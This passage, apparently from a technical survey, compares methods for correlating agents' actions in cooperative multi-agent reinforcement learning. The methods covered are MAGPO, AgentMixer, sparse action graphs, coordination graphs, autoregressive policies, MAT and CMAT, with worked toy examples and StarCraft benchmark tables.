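MAGPO, Li and colleagues' method that did well in the 2025 benchmarks, keeps the central guide and the agents' separate policies closer together. After each improvement to the guide, the agents adopt the product policy closest to it, and the guide restarts from that policy. It can do this because it can represent any product policy by ignoring the other agents' actions.

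Restarting from a product policy at each step lets the team commit to one solution. Suppose two XOR agents play 0 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the guide multiplies the probability of each successful joint action by e before rescaling. If the agents copy the guide's marginals, their probabilities of playing 0 become about 0.64 and 0.36. With repetition, they converge to the joint action (0, 1). Agents that both start at ½ stay there, as they do under exact policy gradients.

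### AgentMixer

AgentMixer trains a joint policy together with the agents' individual policies. Each agent computes action probabilities from its own history. A central network, the Policy Modifier, combines these with the full state to produce the joint policy that collects the data. A consistency condition requires the most likely joint action to consist of each agent's most likely action. After training, the agents act without the modifier.

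The condition is meant to prevent a failure that occurs when agents copy an expert who knows more than they do. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe two agents who must go through one of two passages, each of which fits two small agents or one large one. Each agent knows only its own size. An expert who sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage, but agents who copy the expert can jam that passage when one of them is large. They can avoid this by always using different passages. In a simulated robot task, a policy trained to imitate a fully informed expert did well in training but poorly when the agents had to act on their own observations.

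With continuous actions, AgentMixer meets the condition by taking each agent's average action from its own policy and using the modifier only to set the spread. Its formula for discrete actions doesn't guarantee the condition. For example, if an agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the modifier adds 0 and 1 to their logarithms, the scores become −0.51 and 0.08, so the second action becomes more likely than the first.

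As written, both formulas also give each agent a separate distribution once the full state is fixed, so the joint policy seems to be a product of these distributions. The dependence comes from the modifier's extra information.

The table gives median win rates after 10 million steps on SMACv2, the StarCraft benchmark with random teams and starting positions. MAPPO and AgentMixer agents act on local information alone. In the autoregressive version of MAPPO, agents also use the actions that other agents pass to them. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) uses all agents' observations.

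| Scenario | MAPPO | AgentMixer | Autoregressive MAPPO | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

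AgentMixer uses no communication at deployment, yet it beat MAPPO in all six scenarios and matched or beat MAT. The autoregressive version of MAPPO did worse than plain MAPPO in all six, sometimes by very little. In these battles, using central information during training helped more than letting the agents see each other's actions.

### Dependence along a sparse graph

When agents do need correlated actions at deployment, each may only need to know what a few others will do. In a Bayesian-network policy, arrows connect some agents to others without forming a loop, and each agent conditions on the actions of its parents, the agents whose arrows point to it:

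π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s, parents' actions) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, parents' actions)

With no arrows this is a product policy, and with all n(n − 1)/2 arrows it can represent any joint policy. For 10 agents with 5 actions each, the sizes of the tables per state are:

| Joint policy | Entries |
|---|---|
| Product policy | 50 |
| Each agent conditions on two others | at most 1,250 |
| Full joint table | 9,765,625 |

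The exact figure for two parents is 1,030, because the first agent in the order has no parents and the second can have only one.

Each agent must wait for its parents' choices before acting, so the delay depends on the longest chain of arrows. If a hundred agents form teams of three with no arrows between teams, the teams choose in parallel and finish after three rounds.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any such graph, if gradient training uses exact gradients and the policies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is optimal if the graph has all possible arrows and every combination of parents' actions keeps occurring.

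In the climbing game, if agent A chooses first and agent B knows the best reply to each action, A's three actions lead to rewards of 11, 7 and 6. A therefore picks action 0, and the team reaches the optimum. But if A stops trying action 0 early in training, B never learns the reply that makes it worthwhile. In Chen and Zhang's experiments with exact gradients, the full graph performed best but missed the optimum for this reason, and it was the slowest to converge.

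They also let a network choose the graph from the current observations. On two StarCraft maps, they started with a dense graph and gradually removed all its arrows. The final product policies did better than product policies trained without arrows from the start, which again shows that correlation can help during training. In Aloha, another task, ten agents on a grid send messages that can collide with a neighbour's. A success earns 0.1 and a collision costs 10, so sending is worthwhile only if the risk of collision is below about 1 per cent. Agents with action dependencies did better than independent ones, but they also shared observations, so the gain doesn't show that they needed correlated actions.

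### How many agents to connect

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams*, divide the agents into K subteams with full dependence inside each and none between them. They suppose that the rewards and transition probabilities are sums of separate terms, one per subteam, up to errors ε_r and ε_P. Training with exact gradients then gets within any chosen tolerance of

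2K × [ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ × (number of states) × ε_P / (1 − γ)²]

of the optimal return. Larger subteams reduce the errors, but the bound on training time grows with the square of the sum over subteams of 2^size − 1. For ten agents, this sum is 1,023 with one team and 15 with five pairs, so the bound for one team is about 4,650 times as large.

The bound on the loss is often too weak to use. With γ = 0.99, 100 states, five pairs and an ε_P of just 0.001, the bound is about 9,900, but the largest possible return is 100. The trade-off it describes is still useful for choosing the subteams.

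Chen and colleagues tested it on a small five-agent game, averaging over 50 runs. They fitted the separate terms with a neural network and measured the remaining errors.

| Subteams | Fitted transition error ε_P | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0.00000007 | Joint best |
| Four and one | 0.34 | Joint best |
| Three and two | 0.48 | Third |
| All separate | 0.60 | Worst |

In a similar game with three agents, pairing two and leaving the third separate did slightly worse than keeping all three separate, so more dependence does not always help.

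In larger tasks, they merged the subteams with the strongest dependence, measured by how close the agents were, until the graph reached a limit on the number of arrows. With 15 predators chasing prey, using 50 of the 105 possible arrows gave the best result, and using all 105 gave the worst. Fifty randomly placed arrows did about as well as none. So the choice of arrows mattered more than their number, and distance between agents was a good way to choose them.

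### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph puts the dependence into the value function instead of the policy. The joint value is a sum of terms for pairs of agents, and the agents find the best joint action by passing messages. Suppose ten agents with five actions each stand in a line, and each affects only its neighbours:

1. Agent 1 sends agent 2 five numbers, the best value of their shared term for each action agent 2 could take.
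2. Agent 2 adds these to its shared term with agent 3 and sends agent 3 five numbers in the same way, and so on along the line.
3. Agent 10 picks its best action, and the agents then pass their choices back down the line, each picking its best reply.

This takes 225 pair values instead of 9,765,625 joint ones. In the XOR game, agent 1 learns from the return message which action agent 2 has picked, so a tie causes no clash. However, the agents must communicate at every step, and Chen and Zhang note that Max-Sum, a common message-passing method, is resource-intensive on dense graphs. As in the mean-action method, pairwise terms can't exactly represent a reward that depends on three agents acting together.

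In the line, each agent needs to know only one neighbour's choice, so nine arrows are enough instead of 45. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves more generally that a policy with few action dependencies can still reach the global optimum if its action dependency graph satisfies a condition determined by the coordination graph.

### Autoregressive policies and the Multi-Agent Transformer

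An autoregressive policy lets every agent see all the choices made before its own:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Conditioning each agent's action on the actions of the agents before it follows the chain rule of probability, so it can represent any joint policy. In the XOR game, agent 1 picks an action by coin toss and agent 2 picks the other. In the permutation game, each agent picks evenly among the actions still free, which covers all n! solutions. Stored as separate tables, these conditional policies would need 12.2 million entries for 10 agents with 5 actions, more than the joint table. The method therefore depends on neural networks to generalise across cases.

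MAT is a central controller built on a transformer. An encoder reads all the agents' observations, and a decoder then produces the actions one at a time. MAT trains every agent on the joint advantage, so an early agent can be penalised for a later agent's mistake, as in the small game from Zhao and colleagues. With exact values, training on the joint advantage adds noise but no bias to the first gradient step on each batch, because the later agents' effects average out.

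The order in which agents choose does not affect what a central controller can represent, but it matters if each agent sees only its own observation and the earlier actions. In the XOR variant where agent 1 must match a coin that only it sees, agent 2 can infer the coin from agent 1's action if agent 1 goes first, and the team always earns 1. If agent 2 goes first, it has to guess, and the team earns ½ on average.

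The order also affects training. Some methods learn it, but ten agents have 3,628,800 possible orders. Fu and colleagues drew a new order at random at every step. In the Bridge game, fixing the order instead barely changed the average entropy of their agents' choices (0.71 against 0.74) but raised its standard deviation across runs from 0.03 to 0.28.

The delay grows with the number of agents. If each choice takes 5 milliseconds, ten agents need 50 milliseconds and a hundred need half a second, while independent agents need 5 milliseconds no matter how many there are. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that autoregressive policies converge more slowly than separate ones, especially with many agents.

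Adding dependence may give agents a different style of play without raising their score. On a StarCraft map where two marines face one enemy, Fu and colleagues' autoregressive agents learned to stand still and attack in turn. The enemy kept turning from one marine to the other and died before it reached either. But independent PPO already won every battle on this map with different tactics.

### Latent consensus without an order

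Zhao and colleagues' Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT) tries to keep the coordination of MAT without choosing an order. An encoder reads all the observations and compresses them into one vector, which a decoder refines over several rounds into a consensus vector c. All the agents then choose at the same time:

π(a | o) = P(c | o) × π₁(a₁ | o, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, c)

If c were random, it would work like a shared coin that can also depend on everyone's observations, and it could produce any joint policy. Zhao and colleagues make c a deterministic function of the observations and leave the random version to future work, so their joint policy factorises once the observations are fixed. The same is true of Gupta and colleagues' action graphs, whereas the random votes in Decentralized Master-Mind do correlate the agents' choices.

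CMAT can't alternate between the two solutions of the XOR game, and it may not find either. Its encoder leaves out the agents' positions in the list so that the result doesn't depend on their order. Two agents with identical observations therefore get the same action probabilities, and their expected reward is at most ½ unless the observations include something like an agent number.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss in return is small if the optimal value is close to a sum of one term per agent, where each term may depend on c. They say that the error in this sum disappears once c has enough dimensions. But in the XOR game the error stays at ½ however many dimensions c has, because c depends on the observations and not the actions.

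The experiments used five training runs on each of nine tasks from StarCraft, football and simulated robots. CMAT did better than MAT and the other baselines on most of the tasks, and it was the best on all nine after further training, which the baselines did not receive. The earlier benchmarks did not compare MAT with a product policy that, like CMAT, sees all the observations. The results suggest that MAT's lead over decentralised agents on such tasks comes largely from information and training, not from correlated choices.

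CMAT's delay still grows with the number of agents, because by default it refines the consensus for as many rounds as there are agents. In the ablation, both fewer and more rounds tended to do worse.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Joint policies it can represent | Needs at execution | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent numbers or conventions | Any product policy | Each agent's own number | Partners with other conventions; agents that drop out |
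| Shared seed | Mixtures of product policies; any joint policy if all see the state | Synchronised random numbers | Lost synchronisation; cannot pass on private information |
| Correlated training, separate execution | Product policies | Nothing extra | Separate policies may not match the correlated one |
| Sparse action graph | Dependence along the arrows only | Parents' actions, in order | Missing or badly placed arrows |
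| Coordination graph | The best joint action under pairwise values | Messages in both directions | Effects of three or more agents; dense graphs |
| Autoregressive policy | Any joint policy | All earlier actions, usually all observations | Delay grows with the team; slower training |
| Deterministic consensus | Product policies given all observations | A central network that sees all observations | Cannot alternate between solutions; identical agents |
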